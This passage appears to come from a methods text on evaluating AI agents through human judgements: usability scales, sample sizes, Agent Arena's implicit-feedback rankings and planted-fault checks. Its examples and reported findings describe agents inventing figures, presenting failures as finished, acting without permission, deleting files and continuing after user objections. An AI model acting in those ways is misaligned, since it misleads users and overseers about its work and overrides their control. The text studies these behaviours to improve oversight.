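If an agent has shaped a user's view of the right answer, her approval of its work partly measures its influence on her. Researchers often treat the user as the natural judge of that work because she knows what she wanted and has seen more of the process than anyone else.

*The LLM Effect* (2024) shows how large the anchoring effect can be. Expert annotators' labels matched a language model's 43.9% of the time on average when they labelled transcripts on their own, and 71.5% when they saw the model's suggestions first. Anyone who used the second set of labels as ground truth would have thought the same model was much better.

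A simple formula describes the distortion. Let a be the share of an agent's answers that a judge would have agreed with independently, and let d be the share of disagreements that she gives up after seeing the agent's answer. Then

measured agreement = a + d × (1 − a)

For *The LLM Effect*, d = (71.5 − 43.9) / (100 − 43.9) ≈ 0.49. This means the experts gave up about half of their disagreements, assuming that none of them abandoned an answer that already matched.

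The same influence can hide differences between agents. If two agents deserve 90% and 70%, and each talks people out of half of their disagreements (d = 0.5), they would score 95% and 85%, which halves the gap. The influence can also reverse a ranking if one agent is more persuasive. Suppose agent A deserves 70% but talks people out of 80% of their disagreements, while agent B deserves 80% and talks them out of 40%. A would score 94% and B 88%.

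*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested the effect of showing a model's suggested labels to annotators in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. Those who saw the suggestions adopted many of them, which inflated the model's score when the researchers graded it against the crowdworkers' labels. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels. The suggestions made the crowdworkers more confident but no faster.

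People who delegate a lot may also understand less of what they are judging. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task down and examined the agent's output, but they finished less. The study shows that a more complete result can come from someone less able to confirm that it is correct. It doesn't show that delegation caused the errors, because participants chose how much to delegate.

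Researchers who want an independent measure therefore need judges who have not seen the agent's answers. For the expense report, a second accountant could categorise the original receipts using the policy, and the researchers would compare the two reports. Where several options are defensible, as in Anthropic's trial, they would need several such judges to measure how often people disagree when no agent is involved.

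## Usability testing with agents

In usability tests, researchers give people tasks and watch where they get stuck. These tests help them learn whether the employee could have found out for herself, while she was using the agent, if the expense report was right. A second accountant can establish only whether the report is right.

### A session from start to finish

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, tested two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus, with 31 people in one-hour video calls. Each person had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, such as planning a three-day holiday or making slides for a ten-minute talk. The researchers chose tasks that were familiar to non-specialists, fitted the time, and mattered enough for people to have preferences. They also checked beforehand that the tasks were doable, so the participants' general success is little evidence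 of how they would do on harder work. A holiday plan also has no single right answer, whereas a task with a built-in difficulty, such as an unreadable taxi receipt, gives the observer something definite to look for.

Participants should resemble the people who will use the agent. Most of the 31 participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports a similar gap among its 20 computer science students, who all knew ChatGPT but had little experience of letting software send emails or run commands for them. A screening form should therefore ask separately about experience with chatbots and with agents, and about how closely people scrutinize AI output. In a survey of 500 people, Exponent's *The Human Side of AI Evaluation* (2026) found that enthusiasm for AI and scrutiny of its output were independent, and that high-scrutiny users were more likely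 to check facts. A test with only enthusiastic, uncritical participants could make an agent look easy to use while its errors went unnoticed.

During the tasks, participants think aloud, saying what they are looking at, expecting and wondering about. The interviewer in Shome and colleagues' study sometimes asked what people thought was happening and what would come next, but didn't explain the interface. This brought out misunderstandings that a log would not show. When Operator asked people to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides, some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves. One complained that it was "throwing the job back at me". Thinking aloud probably also makes people watch the agent more closely than they would at their own desks, since they have to describe what it is doing.

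Observers traditionally record whether people complete the task, what errors they make and how long they take. When people use an agent, observers need to split each of these measures into parts. The employee may believe that the report is finished when it contains a false fare. The agent made an error by inventing the fare, and she made another by approving it. If filing takes 14 minutes, she may spend two typing, nine answering email and three checking the result. Observers should time each part themselves, because people often misjudge how much time AI saves them.

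### Scoring ease and workload

At the end, participants usually fill in a questionnaire. The most common is the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke created in 1986. People rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones unfavourable, so

SUS = 2.5 × [sum of (rating − 1) for odd statements + sum of (5 − rating) for even statements]

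The result runs from 0 to 100 but isn't a percentage of anything. Suppose the employee rates the two agents from the first section, A, which invented the taxi fare, and B, which stopped to ask for it:

| Statement (abridged) | A: rating → points | B: rating → points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would like to use it often | 5 → 4 | 3 → 2 |
| 2. Unnecessarily complex | 1 → 4 | 2 → 3 |
| 3. Easy to use | 5 → 4 | 4 → 3 |
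| 4. Would need technical help | 1 → 4 | 2 → 3 |
| 5. Functions well integrated | 4 → 3 | 4 → 3 |
| 6. Too inconsistent | 2 → 3 | 2 → 3 |
| 7. Quick for most people to learn | 5 → 4 | 4 → 3 |
| 8. Cumbersome | 1 → 4 | 3 → 2 |
| 9. Felt confident using it | 5 → 4 | 3 → 2 |
| 10. Had to learn a lot first | 2 → 3 | 2 → 3 |
| Total × 2.5 | 37 × 2.5 = 92.5 | 27 × 2.5 = 67.5 |

Agent A scores 25 points higher, and the employee has answered honestly, but none of the statements is about whether the result is correct. *System Usability Scale (SUS) Score Calculator* also instructs people to mark the midpoint when they feel unable to respond, so the score doesn't distinguish ignorance from a mixed opinion. According to HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), Brooke's original paper reported no test of reliability or validity.

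In Shome and colleagues' study, Operator's average usability score was 88.8 for holiday planning and 69.8 for slides, while Manus averaged 78.0 and 90.6. Which agent scored higher depended on the task, so a single usability score for either would have been misleading. Each average comes from only 10 to 13 people. Fourteen of the 31 participants hit at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a bot, yet people remained charitable even when tasks failed. Shome and colleagues suggest that novelty may explain part of this leniency.

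Workload scales measure what a task demands of a person. The best known is NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. In the simplest version, each item runs from 0 to 100 and the score is the average. On the performance item, 0 means perfect and 100 means failure. If the employee gives agent A's session 20, 5, 10, 10, 10 and 5 in that order, her workload score is 60 / 6 = 10. If she had known that the taxi fare was false, she might have rated her performance 95 instead of 5, which would have raised the score to 25. Her score is therefore low partly because she didn't know about the error.

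### When the software acts by itself

An ordinary program shows every participant the same menu commands, but an agent may check a bank statement for one participant and skip it for the next. This makes differences between participants hard to separate from differences between runs. To avoid this problem and long waits for the agent, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had participants oversee Operator through recorded videos. Recordings show everyone the same behaviour, but participants can't redirect the agent.

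People also stop watching agents work. A participant in *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes an agent with many user controls, said that watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". A test participant with nothing else to do may therefore look more vigilant than a real user. To avoid this, *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 people arithmetic questions as their main job while an agent filled in a spreadsheet. With a small display that changed colour as the agent's errors accumulated, people did better on the spreadsheet than with text updates, and no worse on the arithmetic.

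Since the agent does most of the clicking, the moments that matter most are when the user specifies the task, notices trouble, interrupts or checks the result. Specifying the task is hard because people don't know in advance which details matter. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes users who thought to name a toothpaste brand only when they saw the agent choosing a different one. In Shome and colleagues' study, some people gave the agent only the first step of a task, planning to continue from there, and it treated that step as the whole task.

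Users often fail to notice problems in an agent's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a technology company three tasks to run at once with Magentic-UI. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts at it produced a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find. Three of those six users noticed the estimate, but none of the three got the right answer.

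An interruption can also fail after the user has noticed the problem. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 42 incidents in which intervention failed. In 25, the agent continued or escalated after receiving the user's objection, and in the other 17, users could not regain control. Observers should therefore record both when the user tries to stop the agent and when it stops, although a collection of incidents doesn't show how often these failures happen in ordinary use.

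To test how well people could check an agent's work, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the agent's usual log with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve new participants judged finished results, half of which were wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the log and 77% with the new display. By our calculation from the published averages, people caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each. The gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct results with the new display. People also found errors faster with it (230 seconds against 271), but when they accepted a wrong result, they were more confident in it (4.8 out of 7 against 3.6). With so few people, all of these differences are uncertain. In a satisfaction survey, the extra confidence would probably still have looked like an improvement.

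### A person behind the agent

Researchers can test how people would use an agent before anyone has built it, by having a person secretly play its part. This is called a Wizard of Oz study, a term that *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) traces to around 1980. In Liang, Barik and colleagues' *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), a researcher played an agent for 20 people, who used a chat window to book holiday rentals or buy things online. The six tasks included ambiguous requests, errors and high-risk actions. At the end of the 90-minute session, the researchers told participants that a researcher had been operating the agent.

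The method is good for testing how people react to a particular behaviour. Researchers can have the hidden operator invent a taxi fare in every session and see who notices, or ask for approval at different points. They can't learn from this how often a real agent would invent a fare, or how fast it would work. A human operator also understands vague instructions better than many agents do, so the test may miss problems that such instructions would cause.

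Operators behave differently from one session to the next, even when they follow a script. *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (2026) reports unavoidable variation in a live controller's timing, gaze and reactions. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) avoided much of this by having the operator trigger recorded messages in a robotic voice, in a set order. However, recorded messages can't answer unexpected questions.

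Researchers can also combine a real agent with handmade parts. Before building their new display, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues hand-wrote summaries of real agent runs in three formats. People caught 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Each format came with different tasks, so the format may not have caused the difference.

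### How many participants a problem needs

Suppose a problem affects a share p of users. One participant has a chance of 1 − p of not running into it, and n independent participants all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) fitted this formula to 11 studies of ordinary software. On average, each participant or expert reviewer had a 31% chance of revealing a given problem. At that rate, five participants would have a 1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84% chance of revealing it, which is the basis of the popular advice to test with five users.

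MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* points out that the 85% figure applies only to problems that affect at least 31% of users, on the tasks in the test. The 31% is an average of rates that range from 12% to 58%. At 12%, five people would find a problem only 47% of the time. The lowest rate came from an office suite, where 15 users revealed 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one user each. An agent that works across many programs is probably more like the office suite than a simple calendar. For products with different kinds of users, Nielsen (2000) recommends testing three or four people from each group if there are two groups, and three from each if there are more.

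These numbers are adequate for a confusing button but far too small for rare harmful actions:

| Share of sessions affected | Seen with 5 people | Seen with 20 | Seen with 100 | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 99.9% | almost certain | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | almost certain | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 2,995 |

Suppose an agent deletes the folder of receipts in one claim out of 100. A test with 20 people, one claim each, has an 82% chance of missing the problem. A company that files 3,000 claims a month would lose about 30 folders a month. Even if no folder is deleted in 20 sessions, the true rate could be as high as 14% (the upper 95% confidence limit).

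The formula also assumes that observers recognise a problem when it occurs. Nielsen and Landauer note that observers can miss problems even in ordinary software. If they notice a deletion only half the time, the chance of finding the 1% problem with 20 people falls from 18% to about 10%.

Researchers who want to know how often an agent deletes files should run it thousands of times on test accounts and check the files with a script. These runs can still miss harms that occur only when users phrase a request unusually. Participants are more useful for finding out whether people would notice a deletion, which researchers can plant in every session. If 8 of 20 people notice it, the estimate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 64%. Planting deletions gives an imprecise estimate, but it is much more informative than waiting for deletions that occur in 1% of sessions.

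### Twenty professionals and a missing column

For *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, the October 2026 study of 20 professionals from the previous section, Ma, Iqbal and colleagues recruited five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers at one large technology company. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using GitHub Copilot's agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task contained a trap because the data didn't record who had left, a fact stated in the instructions.

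Left to itself, the agent made up a substitute by using some of the columns to label certain employees as leavers. It then predicted those labels from the same columns, which statisticians call label leakage. The model's accuracy is around 90% or more, but that figure doesn't measure how well it predicts who will actually leave.

Two experts scored the finished work for completeness and validity, starting from a language model's 160 draft scores and changing 15 of them. The researchers also asked participants how their model worked, and used the recordings to rate how much of the decision-making each person had kept. People who kept more tended to submit less complete work (rank correlation −0.59) but understand it better (0.73). Two designers submitted complete work but could answer none of the questions about it. The nine participants who pasted the instructions straight into the agent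 averaged 82% for completeness and 51% for validity, while the five who explored the data and broke the problem down averaged 18% for completeness and 65% for validity.

Of the 15 people who built a model, 11 had label leakage, and none of them noticed. The evidence that people who delegated more also produced more invalid solutions is weaker than the evidence on completeness. The paper reports no significant link between delegation and the validity score. Validity was 62% among people who understood their work well and 51% among those who didn't, which was not a significant difference. People who never built a model also couldn't have label leakage, so those who finished more had more opportunities to make mistakes.

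The ratings are a reason for caution about relying on a closing questionnaire. People who had said beforehand that they trusted AI and were comfortable delegating were more confident in the output (0.68) and more satisfied (0.53), but their work was no better. Their satisfaction seems to have depended more on their prior attitude than on what the agent produced. Stated habits were also unreliable, as seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said they would be.

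The time limit may partly explain the trade-off between finishing and understanding. Participants had 30 minutes for an assessment that job applicants had several days to complete, and someone who spends 20 of those minutes studying the data can't finish much. Participants also chose how much to delegate, and the study covered only one task, one agent and one employer. Ma and colleagues present the results as hypotheses for larger studies. A direct test would randomly assign people to delegate the whole task or to approve it step by step, and give some of them a full day.

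### Stated wishes and a pause button

*Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026) examined what business users want from an agent. The researchers, who work at the software company SAP, drew up eight principles from a workshop and earlier literature, and 22 professionals ranked them. Human control came first, followed by reliability and safety. Nearly all (95%) wanted a person to confirm critical decisions, and 86% wanted to be able to intervene, override the agent or switch it off.

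The researchers then tested three features related to control. They showed 107 people pairs of mock-up screens in which an agent helped a logistics employee load trucks, and asked which screen they preferred. The features varied independently, so each one's effect could be estimated from 1,139 choices:

| Change to the screen | Effect on the chance of being chosen (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Detailed reasoning, status, next steps and sources instead of a loading sign | +37.8 points (31.9 to 41.9) |
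| Warning on low-confidence recommendations | +22.5 points (15.9 to 28.2) |
| Button to stop or pause the agent | +5.1 points (0.0 to 10.1) |

The result for the pause button just missed significance (p = 0.0502) and was clearly not significant after correction for testing several features. The experiment couldn't test whether people need the button, because nothing goes wrong in a mock-up that they would have to stop. Participants who used real agents in Shome and colleagues' study asked for this control, one of them for when the agent is "going off the rails". The experiment is good evidence about what attracts experienced business users to a screen, but none of its participants had to read the detailed reasoning while doing a job.

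### Why an agent that hides its decisions can score well

Users immediately notice the effort of dealing with a question, warning or request for approval, but the harm from a hidden decision usually comes after they have filled in the questionnaire. Agent B loses points for being cumbersome because it asks about the taxi fare, while Agent A loses none because the finance department won't find the false fare until next month. A developer who tried only to raise the SUS score would remove B's question. The same problem affects displays that expose an agent's decisions, such as Sidecar in the previous section, which doubled people's rated mental demand.

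Ease scores are still useful for finding interruptions that serve no purpose. Several users of Magentic-UI objected to approving each item the agent put in a shopping cart, and some had to approve a plan change they had just requested. Removing those requests would make the agent easier to use at little risk. To tell such requests apart from agent B's question, researchers need to know what each interruption prevented.

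A usability test should therefore compare what the user believes the agent did with what it actually did. Before revealing the agent's actions, the observer can ask the employee whether the report is correct, which decisions the agent made for her, and which she would have made differently. The observer can then check her answers against the trajectory and the receipts. *Morae* (2025), a study of an agent that pauses to offer its user choices, counted the decisions that matched people's preferences and also measured time, success and satisfaction.

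The observer should also note which evidence the employee opened, how many steps passed before she noticed an error, and what the agent did between her attempt to stop it and when it stopped. Agent A's record would then list, alongside its usability score of 92.5, that she filed a report she believed was correct, didn't notice one invented fare and opened no receipts.

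## Reading satisfaction and trust from records of real use

An observer can keep such a record for twenty people, but not for the thousands who use an agent every day, though their sessions still leave evidence. The employee may click an approval button, tell the agent that the breakfast belongs under meals, complain, or download the finished report. Researchers call such behaviour implicit feedback when the user did not mean it as a rating, and some evaluators now use it to rank agents.

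### Why evaluators moved from votes to sessions

Arena (2026), the chatbot voting site, dropped pairwise votes when it released its Agent Arena ranking in June. Agent Arena users work with one agent in a single thread. One session that Arena describes took 140 turns and 448 tool calls to build a website listing Italian sports broadcasts. Few people would repeat that work with a second agent to vote. The two runs would also soon become different tasks, because a correction to one agent's draft makes no sense as a reply to the other's.

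Single sessions are also plentiful. Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions in one week, while Computer Agent Arena based its whole ranking on 2,201 votes. Code writing was the largest category of Arena's tasks, at 17.5%, followed by research, planning, and work with images or video.

### How Agent Arena calculates a score

When a user starts a session, the site picks the main model at random. This model, the orchestrator, decides which tools to call. The user doesn't learn which model it is, even after giving feedback.

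Each session then gets an outcome Y for each signal, such as 1 if the user confirmed success and 0 if not. Arena estimates the effect of model t as a difference between two weighted means:

effect of t = (Σ wY / Σ w, over sessions with model t) − (Σ wY / Σ w, over all sessions)

The weight w is q / p, where p is the site's probability of assigning that model and q is the model's probability under a baseline, usually one in which every model is equally likely. The weights stop frequently assigned models from dominating the average.

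Suppose there are three models and 1,000 sessions, and every user clicks a button:

| Model | Chance of assignment | Sessions | Confirmed successes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 500 | 400 (80%) | 0.67 |
| Y | 25% | 250 | 175 (70%) | 1.33 |
| Z | 25% | 250 | 150 (60%) | 1.33 |

The plain average is 72.5%, but the weighted average is 70% because each model counts for a third. Relative to the weighted average, X's effect is +10 points, Y's is 0 and Z's is −10. Arena calls this effect "net improvement". If a fourth model with a 90% success rate is added, the average rises to 75% and X's effect drops to +5, although X itself hasn't changed. The gap between X and Y stays at 10 points, so gaps between models are safer to interpret than their individual net improvement scores.

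Even this gap has a margin of error of about 7 points. In the first ranking, GPT-5.5 at high effort led Claude Opus 4.7 by 1.2 points, 10.7% to 9.5%. For a single yes-or-no signal near 50%, reducing the margin of error to 1.2 points would take about 13,300 sessions per model. If the week's sessions had been spread evenly over the 18 entries in the ranking, each would have had about 7,100. Collecting enough data would take two weeks if every session produced an outcome, but more than four months if only one in ten did. The headline score averages several signals, so its margin differs, but detecting small gaps still takes a lot of data.

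A model added after users have moved on to harder tasks is also hard to compare with the overall average, because its own average covers only the hard tasks while the overall average includes older, easier ones. Reweighting by the probability of assignment can't fix this, since the new model could not have been assigned to the older sessions. Arena reduces the problem by giving recent sessions more weight.

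### Signals from users and signals from the computer

The June ranking averaged five signals. Three came from users, and two came from the agent's computing environment, where it types commands into a program called bash. Agent A, which invented a taxi fare in the expense report, could do well on all of them:

| Signal | Source | What counts as good | Agent A's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | user | the last click on the task is "approve" | she approves it |
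| Praise vs. complaint | user | more praise than complaints | she writes "perfect, thanks" |
| Steerability | user | she accepts the fix after a correction | it moves the breakfast where she asks |
| Bash recovery | environment | few commands between the model's own error and the next working command | no command fails |
| Tool hallucination | environment | the agent never calls a tool that doesn't exist | it calls only real tools |

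User signals depend on what users know and believe. Flattery can increase praise, for the reasons preference studies have shown. Steerability has a similar weakness because it rewards an agent for making the change a user wants, even when the user is wrong. Arena found that corrected agents sounded firm in 26% of cases but declined to make the change in only 2.7%.

A failed command or a call to a nonexistent tool is a fact about the session, whatever the user thinks. However, such facts cover only a small part of the work, since an agent can invent a fare without causing any error. Measuring bash recovery also requires some judgement, because it counts only errors caused by the model, not those caused by the environment. Under Arena's June definition, the count of retries ended at the next command that worked, so an agent could "recover" by listing the files in a folder, without fixing anything.

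### What random assignment does and doesn't establish

Because the site assigns models at random, the people and tasks that each model gets at a given time are the same on average. If model X earns more approvals than model Y by more than chance would explain, X caused the extra approvals. This is an advantage over ordinary product logs, where users choose the model themselves. But the result applies only to models inside Arena's own agent software and to people who choose to use Arena.

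But the experiment only establishes an effect on approvals, which can rise even when success doesn't. Suppose X and Y each complete 700 of 1,000 tasks. Of the users who think their task succeeded, 10% click "approve", and of those who think it failed, 30% click "disapprove". X reports all its failures and gets 70 approvals and 90 disapprovals, so 44% of its ratings are approvals. Y presents 200 of its 300 failures as finished work, and its users believe it. Y gets 90 approvals and 30 disapprovals, so 75% of its ratings are approvals.

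The two models are equally capable, but Y is less honest. Counting silence as failure wouldn't correct the ranking, since Y would still lead by 9% to 7%. More sessions would make the estimates more precise but would still put Y ahead.

Random assignment also protects a comparison from bias only if the comparison includes all the sessions. Steerability covers only the tasks on which a user corrected the agent, and better models need fewer corrections. Suppose users correct model X on 20 hard tasks and it fixes 10 of them, or 50%. They correct model Y on the same 20 hard tasks and on 40 easy ones that X got right the first time. Y fixes 8 of the hard tasks and 36 of the easy ones, or 44 of 60 (73%). Y gets the higher steerability score even though it made three times as many mistakes and fixed fewer of the hard ones. Bash recovery has the same flaw, because a model that rarely makes errors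 may make them only on difficult commands.

It is hard to tell from a record why a user left. The employee may close the window because the report is finished, she has given up, or she has to catch a train. Arena's June definition of steerability counts a correction as unsuccessful if the user gives up. This is reasonable on average, but it is wrong for someone who leaves because it is quicker to fix the last line by hand.

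A download doesn't always mean that the user was satisfied, though people seldom keep files they don't want. Arena (2026) explains that it added one way of downloading files for sessions that had become unusable, so a download in the log can come from a user rescuing half-finished work or from one collecting a finished report. Users who connect an account on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, receive their changes there and have no zip file to download. Arena mentions downloads as feedback but doesn't count them in the ranking.

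The site may also switch to another model mid-session if a response is likely to fail. This helps the user, but both ways of handling the session in the experiment favour unreliable models. If evaluators attribute the whole session to the first model, it gets credit for the second model's work, and if they discard the session, they leave one of the first model's failures uncounted.

Errors in labelling matter too. Someone, or more likely a language model, has to decide whether "great, now it's broken" is praise. If the labels catch a share s of the true successes and wrongly count a share f of the failures as successes, then

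measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

With s at 0.9 and f at 0.1, true rates of 60% and 50% become measured rates of 58% and 50%, so a gap of 10 points shrinks to 8. This is tolerable because the models stay in the same order. Errors that differ between models are a greater danger. If users complain politely to the weaker model because it is so pleasant, f might rise to 0.15 for that model alone, which would raise its measured rate to 52.5%. Evaluators should therefore check a sample of labels for each model separately.

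### The weights and the November revision

In November, Arena revised the method and renamed the ranking the Agent Arena Index. The index averages four signals with equal weights: task completion (the new name for confirmed success), praise against complaint, steerability and bash reliability. Calls to nonexistent tools no longer count toward it.

Dropping one signal can reverse a ranking. Suppose X scores +6, +4, +2 and 0 on the four remaining signals and −17 on nonexistent tools, while Y scores +1 on everything. Y has the higher average across all five signals (+1 to −1), but X has the higher average across the remaining four (+3 to +1). The change also raised the share of the index made up of signals from users from three-fifths to three-quarters.

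Choosing equal weights implies that a point of praise is worth as much as a point of task completion, which few employers would accept. Equal weights also don't give the signals equal influence. If models differ by 30 points on one signal and by 3 on the others, the first will largely decide the ranking. Retry counts also have to be put on a common scale with percentages before they are averaged, and the choice of scale affects how much the retries matter.

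Small changes in a definition can also matter. Arena's help page describes bash reliability in one place as whether a command fails through the agent's own error, and in another as how few retries the agent needs afterwards. An agent that often mistypes commands but corrects them at once would score badly by the first description and well by the second. For readers who care about one kind of behaviour, its own column is more useful than the average.

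### The Arena Alignment Index

An agent that hides its failures can score well on signals from users, so it makes sense to look for hidden failures directly. The Arena Alignment Index, which Arena (2026) published in October, does this for 27 models and 90,000 sessions. It has three signals, defined by Arena as follows, with invented examples from the expense report:

| Signal | Definition | Example |
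|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized action | acting beyond the user's request or permissions | the agent submits the report when she asked for a draft |
| False attribution | attributing something to the user that contradicts the evidence | it writes that she gave the fare as $34 |
| Deceptive completion | claiming that a task is complete when it isn't | it says all six expenses are in, but it left one out |

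GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored among the highest, and newer generations did better than older ones. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had not run.

The large sample is a strength. An even split would give about 3,300 sessions per model. If a model deleted files without permission in 1% of them, there would be about 33 cases, enough to put the true rate between roughly 0.7% and 1.4%. But a model judge presumably labelled the 90,000 sessions, and false alarms matter more when the behaviour is rare. If 1% of sessions contain a failure and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about half of its flags will be wrong.

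None of the three definitions requires the user to have noticed anything. A user can easily see that a file is missing if she needs it the same day, but a skipped check may leave no visible sign. In a related result from June, Arena reported that agents given requests with several parts covered every part in 58% of cases, left one incomplete in 34%, and silently dropped one in 8%. Users who remember exactly what they asked for can catch a dropped part, but others may simply believe the agent if it says the work is done.

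Evaluators could measure how much users notice by counting how many of the sessions that the index flags ended in a complaint, a disapproval or an approval. If users approved most of the sessions with a false claim of completion, that would be direct evidence that task completion scores are too high, and comparing models would show whose scores were inflated most. The comparison would need care, because some users object to a failure, get it fixed and then approve.

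According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), users have been able to connect Gmail, Google Drive and their calendars to the agent since October 27, almost three weeks after the index came out. An unauthorized action can now reach a user's correspondence, so the same behaviour may do more harm today than the October rates suggest.

### How closely people supervise agents

Most users delegate heavily in their first message. In Arena's June data, 45% of opening messages asked for a finished product and another 14% told the agent to work autonomously, while 28% asked for advice and only 1% gave step-by-step directions. After the first reply, 50% of users took back some control and 22% handed over more. Those who took back control may have trusted the agent less after its first reply, or seeing a draft may have made them realise what they wanted, as with the toothpaste brand in the previous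 section.

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file, so a user's choice to let them act without asking can be another sign of trust. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it do so in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

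These two trends do not necessarily conflict. Someone who has switched off permission requests can no longer refuse a bad action and has to interrupt the agent to stop it. The rise in interruptions may therefore reflect a change in how people supervise, with no loss of trust. The figures also compare different people, since those who disliked the agent probably stopped using it before they became experienced.

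Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. That rate could come from either careful or inattentive supervision. Suppose 2% of requests are harmful. A careful user who refuses all of these and 5% of the harmless ones approves 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 93% of requests. A user who pays no attention and refuses 7% at random has the same approval rate, but approves 93% of the harmful requests.

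### Checking and challenging in conversations

People can also supervise an AI system by questioning what it tells them. Biswas and Lin studied 489,283 pairs, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of the 368,644 pairs where they were replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked.

The other 71.3% count as "accepting", meaning only that the user went on without a visible objection. This would include users who looked up the answer elsewhere and found it correct, as well as users who never read it. The records don't include clicks on sources or searches on other sites. Although 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, only 1.33% contained a written-out web address, so users often had nothing to click.

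The study also leaves out answers that received no reply. If each of its 98,007 conversations ended with an answer from the chatbot, about one answer in six is missing. These answers often matter most, because the user may have stopped asking and acted on them.

Users tended to check and challenge answers more when those answers expressed uncertainty, with a slight tilt towards checking. More scrutiny therefore isn't necessarily a bad sign, and an evaluator who treated every question as a sign of distrust would mark a system down for expressing uncertainty. Scrutiny was also concentrated in certain conversations, so the average is a poor guide to any one user's behaviour.

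A language model assigned the labels. One person reviewed 200 of the replies it had labelled as checks and agreed with 89% of the labels, then reviewed 200 it had labelled as challenges and agreed with 92%. That review couldn't show how many checks and challenges the model had missed. The conversations were with chatbots, and many came from people who had chosen to share them publicly, so the 28.7% is a poor estimate for agents at work.

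### What an approval can mean

When the employee approves her report, she has no objection strong enough to stop her at that moment, given what she has seen. She may have checked every receipt, or liked the layout, or wanted to get on with her day. The design of the page can also lead people to click. At the end of a task, Arena instructs users to give feedback to continue or to choose "keep working", so some approvals may come from people who just want to move on.

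Approvals are more informative when they commit the user to something or come later. Users who connect GitHub can look through an agent's changes line by line and decide whether to merge them into their project. Merging commits them to using the code, so it is probably better evidence of satisfaction than a click on a button, and better still if nobody has undone the change a month later. A merge still doesn't prove that the user read the code or that the code is right. For the expense report, the equivalent would be a claim that the employee didn't have to correct after the finance department checked it against the receipts.

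## Checking human judgements against known outcomes

The finance department's check is useful because it doesn't depend on what the employee thought of the agent. Researchers can build similar checks into a study to find out how often its judges are wrong and in which direction. But these checks require an outcome that someone can establish, which rules out decisions like those in Anthropic's trial with analysts, where both options were defensible.

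### Planting faults and verifying work

Researchers plant faults by changing one detail in some reports they know to be correct, such as a taxi fare from $43 to $34, and then give judges both the altered and unaltered reports. The hit rate is the share of faulty reports that judges reject (100% minus over-reliance). The false-alarm rate is the share of correct reports that they reject (the same as under-reliance).

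Judges who suspect a test will look harder than usual. *SusBench* (2025) added manipulative design features to shopping websites and later asked 29 participants where they thought the features had come from. Twenty-five thought they came from the websites, and four suspected the researchers had added them. Planted faults should be about as rare as real ones, because someone who finds an error in every second report will stay more alert than someone who finds one a month. Planting a changed digit tests only whether judges notice changed digits, and they might still miss an agent that searched an employee's private mail.

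Researchers can look for real faults by having an accountant compare a random sample of finished reports with the receipts. The accountant shouldn't see the agent's closing message or the judges' verdicts, since either could anchor the accountant's own judgement. The sample has to be random because checking only the reports that drew complaints would miss faults nobody noticed.

When people estimate a quantity, such as the time an agent saved them, researchers can check the estimate by measuring that quantity directly. Some faults only appear later. An agent that files expense reports might claim the same hotel bill in March and again in June, and a reviewer who checks one report at a time would miss it. Researchers can catch this by following every accepted report for a period they set in advance, such as six months.

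### How much approved work is faulty

Suppose an agent files 1,000 expense reports and 200 of them are faulty. Judges reject 60% of the faulty reports and 10% of the sound ones:

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Sound | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 800 approved reports, 80 are faulty, or 10%. In general, if b is the share of all work that is faulty, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

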